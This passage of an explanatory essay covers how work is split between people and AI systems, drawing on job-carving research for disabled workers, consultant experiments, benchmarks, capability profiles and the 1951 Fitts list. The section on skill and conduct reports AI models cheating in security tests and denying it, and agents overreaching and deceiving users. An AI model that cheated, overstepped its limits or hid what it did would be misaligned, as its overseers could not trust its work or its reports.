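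To test job carving alone, researchers would have to give two groups the same discovery, job search and coaching, but negotiate task changes for only one. Neither trial did this, and Bentolila and Domenella leave it to future research to determine which components matter.

Earlier research on supported employment also favours the package. Kregel, Wehman and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Review of Evidence-Based Employment Practices for Youth and Adults*, examined 92 articles and concluded that good results come from combining personal assessment, an individual job search, intensive training at work and continuing support. Jobsupport, an Australian employment service, paid for the review, which names it as the country's best provider. Still, the review's conclusion fits the restroom-cleaning studies, where training made a large difference. Someone with a well-carved job but no coach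 might fail at it, so a trial of carving alone could make carving look useless.

### What gets in the way

In *Exploring the Job Carving Process for Individuals with Disabilities*, Ho (2018) considers the research on job carving too weak to establish it as an evidence-based practice. Ho ran three focus groups and 19 interviews with people who knew the process, mainly employment specialists and employers' representatives. They described four obstacles: a lack of awareness, rigid systems, communication breakdowns and pressures on employers.

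Rigid systems are a particular problem for carving, because an employer with fixed job descriptions may have no way to hire someone for part of one. OHSU dealt with this by creating a new job classification, but the resulting job was more standard. Awareness and communication depend more on the specialist. According to a summary from Virginia Commonwealth University, employers in focus groups wanted specialists to spend time in the business, learn what it needs and explain what support it would get. Fesko's guide gives much the same advice, which suggests that employers and trainers agree about the method and that specialists don't always follow it.

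Lauren Avellone, one of the researchers on the Virginia trial, told a US Senate committee that specialists often lack the training to do so. *All Means All* (Avellone, 2024) reports that between 60% and 90% of people with high support needs get jobs in research projects, but that ordinary services don't achieve this. The US has no national qualification for the role, and Avellone thinks many specialists leave because they are asked to do work they weren't trained for. The caseworkers in Spain had trained for the trial and passed an exam, so an average service might get worse results.

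Avellone also disagrees with any plan that leaves support entirely to co-workers after the job coach gradually withdraws. Supervisors, procedures and equipment change, so she thinks people with significant support needs require periodic visits from a specialist for as long as they work. She and her colleagues have seen successful jobs put at risk because nobody paid for those visits. Transport can be a more basic obstacle, and service providers have told her that getting someone to a job is often harder than finding them one.

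### Small jobs

A more fundamental criticism is that a job made from tasks other people don't want may be dull, with few hours and no prospects. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where about 100,000 people, 4% of the workforce, have "flexjobs". These are ordinary jobs adapted for people whose ability to work is permanently and severely reduced. The employer pays only for the work the person is judged able to do, and the local authority tops up the wage.

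Bredgaard (2025), in *Inclusive Job Design*, finds that employees in flexjobs report less variety and autonomy than other workers, and fewer chances to learn or win promotion. They often do support tasks outside the main work of the organization. Yet they are just as satisfied and motivated as other workers, and find their work just as meaningful. Bredgaard suggests that after years without work, simply having a job gives people a strong sense of purpose. Low expectations may also explain their satisfaction, and equal satisfaction is a weak reason to deny someone a promotion.

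Bredgaard illustrates the problem with a teaching case about Karen, whose job accommodates her back injury but almost nothing else about her. She used to work on the production line of a biscuit factory, and after the injury she returns for 10 hours a week in its reception. Her colleagues are too busy to train her properly, and they give her the simplest work, such as sending out invoices. She is pleased to have a job, but she misses the company's social events and wants more varied and important tasks.

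Flexjobs come with a wage subsidy and serve a much broader group than customized employment does, so the Danish findings may not apply to every carved job. Carmen, for instance, likes a consistent routine and might not welcome the variety that Karen wants. Some participants in the Spanish trial also chose short hours to keep their benefits, and OHSU limited its aides' hours for the same reason. In such cases, the problem is at least partly the rules on benefits.

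Practitioners also reply that a narrow job can matter a great deal. Avellone describes two autistic men with significant support needs who work at a hospital in Richmond, Virginia. A.J. restocks carts of gowns, gloves and masks, a job the hospital created after an accreditation review found the carts poorly supplied. Damien checks how the pharmacy stores its medicines, removes expired ones and delivers chemotherapy drugs to outpatients. Pharmacists used to do this when they had time, which they rarely did. Since he took over, the hospital has had fewer medication errors and chemotherapy patients have had shorter waits. Both men have been employed for more than 10 years.

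Avellone chose these two cases to persuade senators, and we can't tell from them how many carved jobs turn out like this. They do show that a job can be narrow without being trivial. But doing work that matters to patients doesn't give A.J. or Damien a route to promotion. Avellone herself largely accepts the criticism and calls for better jobs, with higher wages, more full-time work and more chances to advance.

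### The worker's part in the negotiation

Karen's job might have turned out better if someone had asked what she wanted before deciding her tasks. Customized employment is supposed to make sure someone asks. In the Spanish version, the caseworker and the job seeker together choose at least three companies to approach, and the proposal to an employer has to reflect the person's interests as well as their skills.

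Ho's interviewees named valuing and involving the disabled person as one of six things that help carving succeed. But they were specialists and employers, who may overstate how much say workers have. The Spanish researchers surveyed the participants themselves, with a questionnaire that Plena inclusión had rewritten in easy-to-read language.

The trial measured participants' work and training, the people they met and how they felt. One question was whether having a plan for work had allowed them to make more decisions and be in charge of their own lives. The trial did not measure output or profit at the companies involved, although an employer will agree to a carved job only if it helps the business.

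## The consultants' experiment: people could not see where AI would fail

Job developers watch a person work to learn what they can do before anyone agrees on a job. People who use AI at work decide many times a day which tasks to give it, usually without that preparation. A large experiment with management consultants shows how this can go wrong.

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They ran the experiment in 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and released their first results that September. The journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026.

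Every consultant first did an exercise without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively. The worst performers lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus, so the consultants had good reason to try.

About half of them, 385, worked on 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas for a neglected market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such tasks well from simple instructions. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed how to read it, and GPT-4 tended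 to reach the wrong conclusion.

| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: time taken (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 improved the consultants' answers and made them work about 25% faster. The half who had done worse on the first exercise gained the most, but the other half improved too. Graders with experience in footwear design later marked the answers again, without knowing who had used AI, and found an even larger gain in quality.

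On the brand case, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points, from about 84% to 65%, averaged over the two AI groups. The consultants with access could have ignored the AI and worked through the case themselves, as the control group did.

Their mistakes were also hard for others to spot. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would sometimes have preferred wrong advice.

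### What the experiment still shows

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and its failure on one business case is not evidence of whether a current model would fail on it. Even in 2023, the 19-point difference did not estimate how often AI misled consultants in their normal work, because the researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would fail and had adjusted it over several rounds of testing.

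The experiment is more useful as evidence about people than about GPT-4, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong but couldn't control whether the consultants would notice. Most of the consultants with AI still got the right answer, but GPT-4 seems to have misled about one in five. That is a lot for trained people doing a familiar kind of work with their bonuses at stake.

It is less clear why they went wrong. Some may have believed that GPT-4 could handle the case. Others may have suspected that it couldn't but found checking tedious, and the AI users did spend less time on the case. The reported results cover the consultants' answers and timing but not what they expected GPT-4 to be good at, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Better information about where the AI fails would help the first group much more than the second.

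Training in how to use GPT-4 didn't help on the brand case. The trained consultants did about 10 points worse than those who had GPT-4 without training, though the difference may be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The training covered effective ways to use the AI, which is different from knowing which tasks to keep away from it. According to MIT Sloan, Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, wants organizations to have an onboarding phase in which employees find out where AI works well and where it doesn't, and get feedback on their performance. Such a phase resembles discovery in customized employment.

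Consultants in 2026 have had three more years of practice with AI, so they may be better at judging where it will fail. But as Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out, a new model can move any task from one side of the frontier to the other, so experience with one model may mislead people about the next. Current models can also still present a mistake convincingly, as GPT-6 Astra did in its work for Epoch AI.

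### Why a good average can mislead

The consultants may well have known that GPT-4 was generally good at business tasks, but they needed to know whether it was good at this one. Joshua Gans's model, in which a user crosses a bridge with short and long spans, explains how a decision based on the AI's average ability goes wrong.

Gans gives the net value of using AI on a task as

1 − error / *q*,

where *q* is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, and low when they are costly. A user who can't tell the AI's good areas from its bad ones should adopt it only if the average error across their own tasks is below *q*.

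A benchmark may report a different average. If it gives every gap in the AI's knowledge equal weight, however wide the gap is, it understates the error that users experience by a factor of

1 + CV²,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, where the spans have a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 3, the factor is 1.36. If the AI's points of knowledge fall at random, the factor is 2.

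Suppose managers adopt a system as soon as its benchmark error falls below *q*. With a factor of 2, any system whose benchmark error is between half of *q* and *q* will look worthwhile to them but do the staff who rely on it more harm than good. Gans predicts that such companies will see frustration, workarounds and distrust after a promising evaluation. He derives this from his assumptions and did not observe it in companies.

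One of those assumptions, that users' tasks are spread evenly over everything they might ask, is doubtful. It guarantees that most of their tasks fall in the wide gaps. Real users may bring AI mainly the tasks it does well, in which case a benchmark could understate how well it performs for them. The revised version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans 2026), gives a more general condition: a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organization uses it for most are those it handles worst.

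### A firm with its own mix of tasks

The mix can matter a lot. Suppose a builders' merchant is choosing between two AI systems to match suppliers' invoices to delivery notes. Most of its suppliers are small firms that write their invoices by hand, but the public benchmark consists mainly of typed ones.

| Type of invoice | System A's error rate | System B's error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of firm's invoices |
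|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 2% | 6% | 90% | 40% |
| Handwritten | 30% | 12% | 10% | 60% |

The overall error rate is the sum of each type's error rate multiplied by its share. On the benchmark, System A gets 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% wrong, and System B gets 6.6% wrong. On the firm's own invoices, System A gets 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8% wrong, almost twice System B's 9.6%.

System A's error rate rises by 14 points because handwriting's share of the documents is 50 points higher at the firm than in the benchmark, and System A's error rate is 28 points higher on handwriting than on type (0.5 × 28 = 14). The benchmark would have been reliable if the firm had the same mix of documents or if System A were equally accurate on handwriting and type.

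The firm handles 1,000 invoices a month. A clerk costs £1 per invoice matched and makes no mistakes. The AI is free, but each of its mistakes costs £10, so it is worth using on any type of invoice where it gets fewer than 10% wrong. Without AI, the firm would pay the clerk £1,000 a month.

| Monthly cost | AI does all the invoices | AI does typed, clerk does handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| System A | £1,880 | £680 |
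| System B | £960 | £840 |

A manager who saw only the benchmark would choose System A for the whole job, expecting its mistakes to cost £480 a month, but they would cost £1,400 more than that. A manager who also knew the firm's mix of invoices would choose System B and save £40 compared with using the clerk. The best choice is to divide the job between System A and the clerk. System A is better than System B at typed invoices, and its weakness at handwriting doesn't matter if the clerk handles the handwritten ones.

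The economic case for carving out tasks for AI is that a very uneven system can be the best choice for part of a job even when it is a bad choice for the whole job. In a related paper, *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) conclude that training an AI for the highest overall accuracy is generally not the best approach, because people combine its predictions with their own checks and analysis.

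To divide the work, the merchant needs to know its mix of invoices and each system's error rate on each type. It can learn the mix by counting a month's invoices. The error rates are harder to get from a single benchmark score, so Gans wants providers to report performance by task category so that each organization can reweight the results for its own work. A capability profile, a set of separate scores for a system's abilities, is meant to go further and predict results on new tasks.

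Dividing tasks by type works only if people can recognize the type in advance. This is easy in the invoice example, because anyone can see whether an invoice is handwritten. The consultants had no such signal. They could not tell whether the interview notes contradicted a spreadsheet until they had read both carefully, which was much of the work.

A division of tasks that works can also become outdated. If the merchant never gives System A any handwriting, the merchant won't notice when an update fixes the problem. Gans calls this the abstention trap. People learn only about the tasks they delegate, so they may not benefit from improvements on other tasks. The merchant could avoid the trap by giving each new version a small batch of handwritten invoices that the clerk also matches.

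### Evidence of a smooth decline

The largest study of AI on ordinary work tasks found a much gentler decline than the idea of a jagged frontier suggests, at least when it compared tasks by length. That idea implies that AI does well up to some hidden edge and then fails. The study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested 41 models on 6,648 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The researchers had first used GPT-4 to select tasks where AI might save at least 10% of a worker's time. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings of the results.

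The main measure was whether a manager would accept the work without edits, and 60% of the results met it, although only 27% were better than an average worker's. Success fell slowly as tasks got longer. A model that succeeded on 60% of tasks that take a person one hour would succeed on about 53% of those that take ten hours.

Earlier research by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had found a much steeper decline, mainly on software and research tasks. The decline can be steep when the steps of a task depend on one another. If each step has a 99% chance of success and any failure ruins the task, a model will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Longer office tasks don't seem to behave like this. A weak paragraph may not ruin a long report the way one wrong line might stop a program from running.

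Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI's progress is more like a rising tide than a series of crashing waves. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. This is good evidence against AI going from failing to succeeding at a whole group of tasks very quickly, and it makes overall progress easier to plan for.

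Success clearly declined with task length in only about half of the occupational groups, by between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points for a tenfold increase. In the others, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Average success ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69% on the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair jobs. These figures are already out of date, because the newest models that Mertens and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in 2025.

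Another weakness of the ratings is that they measure whether an experienced worker thinks a manager would accept the result, and the consultants' experiment showed that AI can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The workers rejected 40% of the results as they stood, so they weren't easily impressed, but some of the work they accepted may have contained mistakes that only a careful check would find.

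### How smooth averages hide sharp failures

A smooth average can include sudden failures on particular tasks. Suppose AI succeeds on 60 of a company's 100 one-hour tasks. It might have a 60% chance of success on each task, in which case the company has to check everything. Or, with the same average, it might always succeed on the same 60 and always fail on the other 40, in which case the company should find those 40 and keep them for its staff.

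Researchers can't easily distinguish these situations using the worker ratings, because five models attempted each example and the ratings averaged about one per answer. They would need to give the same model the same task many times.

Sharp limits can even produce a smooth curve. Suppose a model can summarize contracts of up to 20 pages and plan events for up to 50 guests, fails beyond those sizes, and has a similar limit in each of thousands of other kinds of work. The limits correspond to different amounts of human working time, so when researchers plot success against time for all the tasks together, the sudden drops blend into a gradual decline.

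A nearly flat curve also makes it harder to divide up a job. If success fell steeply with length, a company could give AI the short tasks and keep the long ones. But on these estimates, choosing tasks a tenth as long would raise success only from 60% to about 66%. Whether AI succeeds must depend mostly on other features of the task, such as whether two sources conflict, as they did in the brand case. A company has to find those features in its own work, because an average over thousands of other people's tasks won't reveal them.

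## Measuring an AI system's skills before giving it tasks

A company can try an AI system on its own tasks to find out where the system is reliable, but each trial takes time and may reveal little about the next task. A capability profile offers a shortcut by scoring the system's abilities separately, so the company can compare those scores with what a task needs.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system to a high jumper. If we know only that an athlete cleared 85% of her jumps, we can't predict the next one, because the bar may have been low. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. The paper argues that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to use than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because a company can plan around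 failures it can foresee.

### From test questions to a profile

To measure what a question demands of an AI system, Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities, such as planning, working memory and perceiving emotions. They wrote a rubric for each, from level 0 (the question doesn't need the ability) to level 5 (it needs a very high degree of it). GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then used the rubrics to rate more than 19,000 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings for them disagreed too much. They combined the other 16 into eight groups because hard questions tend to demand several abilities at once, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

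Each AI system answers the questions, and a statistical model works backwards from the right and wrong answers to the system's level on each ability. For a single ability, the system's margin is

*m* = *c* − *D*,

where *c* is the system's level and *D* is the question's demand. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra level of demand makes a question about 2.7 times as difficult.

Most questions need several abilities, so the model has to combine the margins. Suppose a system has a level of 5 in language and 1 in planning, and a question demands 2 and 3. The margins are +3 and −2. If strengths could fully make up for weaknesses, the average margin of 0.5 would give a 62% chance of success. Prunty and colleagues instead use a formula that gives more weight to the weakest ability:

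*z* = −ln[(*e*^(−*m*₁) + *e*^(−*m*₂)) / 2].

Here *z* is −1.3, and the chance of success, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), is only 21%, because the system's excellent language ability does little to make up for its weak planning. (This calculation leaves out a constant that the researchers estimate from the data.)

### From a job to a suitability score

For the other half of the method, which concerns the work, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job, from warehousing to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then designed an imaginary "robot helper" for each one by choosing five abilities and dividing 100 points among them.

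A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability levels, weighted by these points. If employees gave language 60 points and planning 40, the system above would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, all of which now have successors. All six were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. That result would help a company choose a system, but it is less useful for choosing the system's tasks. The scores varied little between activities because employees valued much the same abilities in nearly all of them.

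The activities, such as "problem solving" and "computer use", may also be too broad. Fesko considered even "photocopying" too vague for a task list. The researchers tried a finer division in interviews, where a customer service employee rated the abilities needed for specific duties, such as informing customers about their rights. This seems more useful for dividing up a job.

### How well profiles predict

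Prunty and colleagues checked their profiling method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves. The method recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92). But they used the same formula to produce the simulated answers and to analyse them, so this result shows only that the method works if its assumptions are true. They did not test whether the scores predict success at work.

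The suitability scores also reflect how much an ability matters, which is different from how much of it a task needs. Memory might be a receptionist's most important ability, but an ordinary memory might be enough. A score of 3.4 therefore can't be converted into a chance of success, and the researchers recommend using the scores only to decide what to pilot.

Better evidence comes from ADeLe, the earlier method they built on. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 models. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether that model would answer a question correctly. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

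The main measure, AUROC, is how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, as does using a benchmark average, which gives every question the same chance. The program scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched the program on familiar kinds of question but did worse on the new tasks and benchmarks.

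These results are good, but at 0.75, about one pair in four is still in the wrong order. Real work probably differs from benchmarks more than benchmarks differ from one another, so predictions about real work may be worse. The drop on new benchmarks was also largest for reasoning models, the type that now leads the field.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' success varied greatly even among prediction tasks that used the same dataset, and that expertise in the subject did not explain the variation. A company would therefore still need to test a system on each task it plans to delegate, but a profile can shorten the list of tasks to test, much as discovery narrows a job seeker's search before they try the work.

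### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) concludes that more capable AI systems are not automatically more reliable, and recommends measuring reliability separately. Its measures include whether a system gives the same result when it repeats a task, and whether it still works when conditions change slightly.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues gave each model every question six times, then calculated its chance of being right at least once in four tries and its chance of being right all four times. They included a question only if it was so easy that a leading model's failure would look absurd and at least three out of four people answered the original version correctly.

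The two measures can differ widely. If a system has a 95% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries is 1 − 0.05⁴, or more than 99.99%, while its chance of succeeding all four times is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The final column below applies the second calculation to each model's average score.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All four, if independent |
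|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low reasoning effort | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 81.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 31.3% |

All the models got four out of four more often than this calculation predicts, because each tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. Repeated tries make it possible to tell consistent failures from occasional ones, which the worker ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected did not. On the exam's strictest measure, which requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, about half the shortfall came from questions that the model got wrong in all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

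Consistent failures are easier to manage if someone can recognize the tasks that cause them, but this may be difficult. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake on four versions of a question, it usually failed only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. The versions differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. They would presumably get almost identical ratings for the abilities they require, so a capability profile could not predict which one a model would fail. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

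Ordinary work should contain fewer of these traps, but errors on similar tasks seem to accumulate almost as fast as they would if they were independent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered a typical version correctly on all four attempts 93.8% of the time. If errors were independent across versions, it would have done this for all four versions 77.4% of the time, and it actually did so 80.5% of the time.

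### Gains and risks

The same error rate can matter much more in one task than in another. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations on two scales from 0 to 5. The models estimated how much time or money an expert would save by using AI, after allowing for the work of checking its output, and how much the AI would add to the risk of harm.

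Average gains ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across the occupations, and average risks from 1.50 to 4.16. A company that looked only at what AI could do would treat health informatics specialists and document management specialists alike, because their expected gains were almost the same, at 3.71 and 3.74. But the risk was 3.58 for the first occupation and 2.69 for the second.

Risks also vary within an occupation. AI has a favourable balance of gain and risk in most document management tasks, but not in guarding documents against security breaches. Of the 74 high-risk tasks across all the occupations, most were in cybersecurity and only one offered a high gain. Chawla and colleagues see the best opportunities in the 233 tasks with high gain and medium risk, although the 39 with high gain and low risk look like a safer place to start.

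They expect some of this unevenness to last. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but attackers will still try to manipulate them, and a more capable system may do more damage if they succeed. If this is right, some tasks should stay with people even after AI can do them well.

Six human experts agreed with 97% of the gain ratings and 93% of the risk ratings in a sample of 90 tasks. But they saw the models' scores and a summary of the reasons before giving their own, which probably encouraged them to agree. The ratings are essentially AI models' assessments of how useful and dangerous AI models are, and models have a poor record of assessing themselves.

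### Whether a system knows when it will fail

Many escalation plans rely on a system passing a case to a person when it is unsure. This works only if the system is more confident on the cases it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software problems, then asked the same models to review each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct.

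| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A company that sent a solution to a person only when the estimate was below 70% would have missed 72% of the failures. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced this to 45%, which is still too high for most purposes.

Lowering every estimate can correct for overconfidence, but it doesn't help a company tell good work from bad. The three models' ordinary reviews scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. A second opinion from another model might not have helped either. Before the work began, all three models made the same forecast for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

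Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found somewhat more self-knowledge. Every model they tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which programming tasks they could do. In one experiment, they offered each model nine contracts in a row, with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. Each model could do about half of the tasks. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet improved mainly by becoming more cautious, since it got no better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. A company that wants this benefit has to give the system the results of its earlier cases.

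Those models are now old, but newer studies have also found overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models about to start a set of computer tasks overestimated their success by 13 to 38 percentage points. The smaller models overestimated the most, which is a particular problem for companies that want a cheap model to do the easy cases and pass the hard ones to an expensive model. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents carrying out tasks step by step. Their judgments after a task were more accurate than their forecasts, but the models were still generally overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues had found that reviewing finished work helped less than forecasting, perhaps because their reviewers could read the code but not run it.

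A model's confidence can still be useful on some tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* reports that models were often more accurate when their estimates were closer to 0% or 100%, so a company could send cases with estimates near the middle to a person. It should first check on its own cases how often the confident answers are wrong. Where possible, it is safer to escalate cases based on something anyone can see, such as whether an invoice is handwritten.

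### When the model changes

A profile describes one version of a model at one setting. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. The score on vision questions rose from 30.5% to 62.4%, but on reasoning and language it rose only from 81.5% to 83.3%. A company that had not given Fable 5.1 tasks involving pictures would have had good reason to reconsider with Fable 5.2, but its decisions about language tasks might have needed little change.

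Changing a setting can matter almost as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort, as a company might do to save money. Customers also don't always choose when to switch models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went out of service before the final round of tests, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

None of these studies establishes how long a profile stays valid, so it is safest to assume that it expires whenever the version or setting changes. Prunty and colleagues separated the profile of the system from the profile of the work partly so that a company could test a new model without surveying its employees again. Zhou and colleagues found that a small sample of their questions produced nearly the same profiles as the full set, which would make frequent testing easier.

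A company's own tests need more care. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the tasks testers choose, and who or what judges the results, can affect how agents rank and whether one is deployed. Job coaches also return when something changes at work, but they can usually expect the worker's other skills to be about the same, whereas an AI update can change many skills at once.

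### Skill and conduct

Prunty and Zhou's profiles do not measure whether a system stays within its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this by looking for cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 cybersecurity test runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. OpenAI's later models cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4 (11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol), but differences this small may be due to chance. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked.

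Agents also overstep in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other tasks went as intended.

Asking a system how it would behave is no substitute for testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in tests that included lying under pressure and breaking rules. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions were just as accurate when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. They also described themselves more favourably than they described other agents. Training a model on a record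 of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed its behaviour, which left the record partly out of date.

Prunty and colleagues suggest adding tendencies such as risk tolerance and responses to ambiguity to future profiles, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also aims to measure AI systems' tendencies. Better measurements would help a company choose a system. But every model the AI Security Institute tested for cheating tried to cheat, so a company should also enforce the limits on a system's tasks rather than rely on the system to obey them. For example, a system that may handle only invoices under £500 should have no access to larger ones.

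## The 1951 air traffic control report: dividing work by who does it better

A profile of an AI system can help a company decide what the system should do, but the company also has to decide what its staff will do. The obvious rule is to give each task to whoever does it better. The best-known version of this rule comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control.

At busy American airports around 1950, more aircraft could arrive at once than controllers could land, and delays occasionally lasted several hours. The Air Navigation Development Board was planning new equipment and wanted to know what research it needed on the people who would use it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) set out a long-range plan for this research. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it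 with nine other psychologists.

The 1951 report described four possible systems. Machines might do everything, with or without people monitoring them. Machines might do most of the work and leave certain critical functions to people. Or people might stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them. To choose among these, the board had to know what people and machines each did better, and there were few rules for deciding. Deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines is called function allocation, and human factors researchers usually trace it to this report.

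For most of the century, psychologists had selected and trained people to suit existing equipment. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, stated a newer principle in its foreword: "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines". Customized employment applies much the same principle to jobs.

### The list

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
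|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, such as forming a principle from many observations | Doing many different things at once |
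| Exercising judgment | |

Some of these entries came from experiments. The human eye could detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, for example, but disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling their aircraft by instruments. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other statements were little better than informed opinion and that they could not foresee what future machines would do.

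Only part of the list still holds for AI systems. Recalling facts is now one of their strongest abilities. Routine work is a less certain strength, since language models can be erratic even on nearly identical questions. But the old contrast partly holds in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the models were strong at deduction and weak at interpreting pictures. Anyone using such a list today would need to retest each entry for each new model.

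### Objections to comparing people with machines

By the early 1960s, critics were arguing that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them item by item was a mistake. People are more flexible and machines are more consistent, so a system may need both for the same task. The critics also pointed out that once someone can describe a human task precisely enough to compare it with a machine's work, an engineer can probably build a machine that does it better. If engineers keep applying the rule, they will eventually design people out of the system.

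One reply is that the abilities the list reserved for people, such as judgment, were the ones nobody could describe precisely. This reply was stronger in 1951 than it is now, because AI systems learn many tasks from examples without anyone describing how to do them.

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that a machine cannot take over one part of a job and leave the rest as it was, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They conclude that asking "who does what" cannot produce a good division of work, and would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

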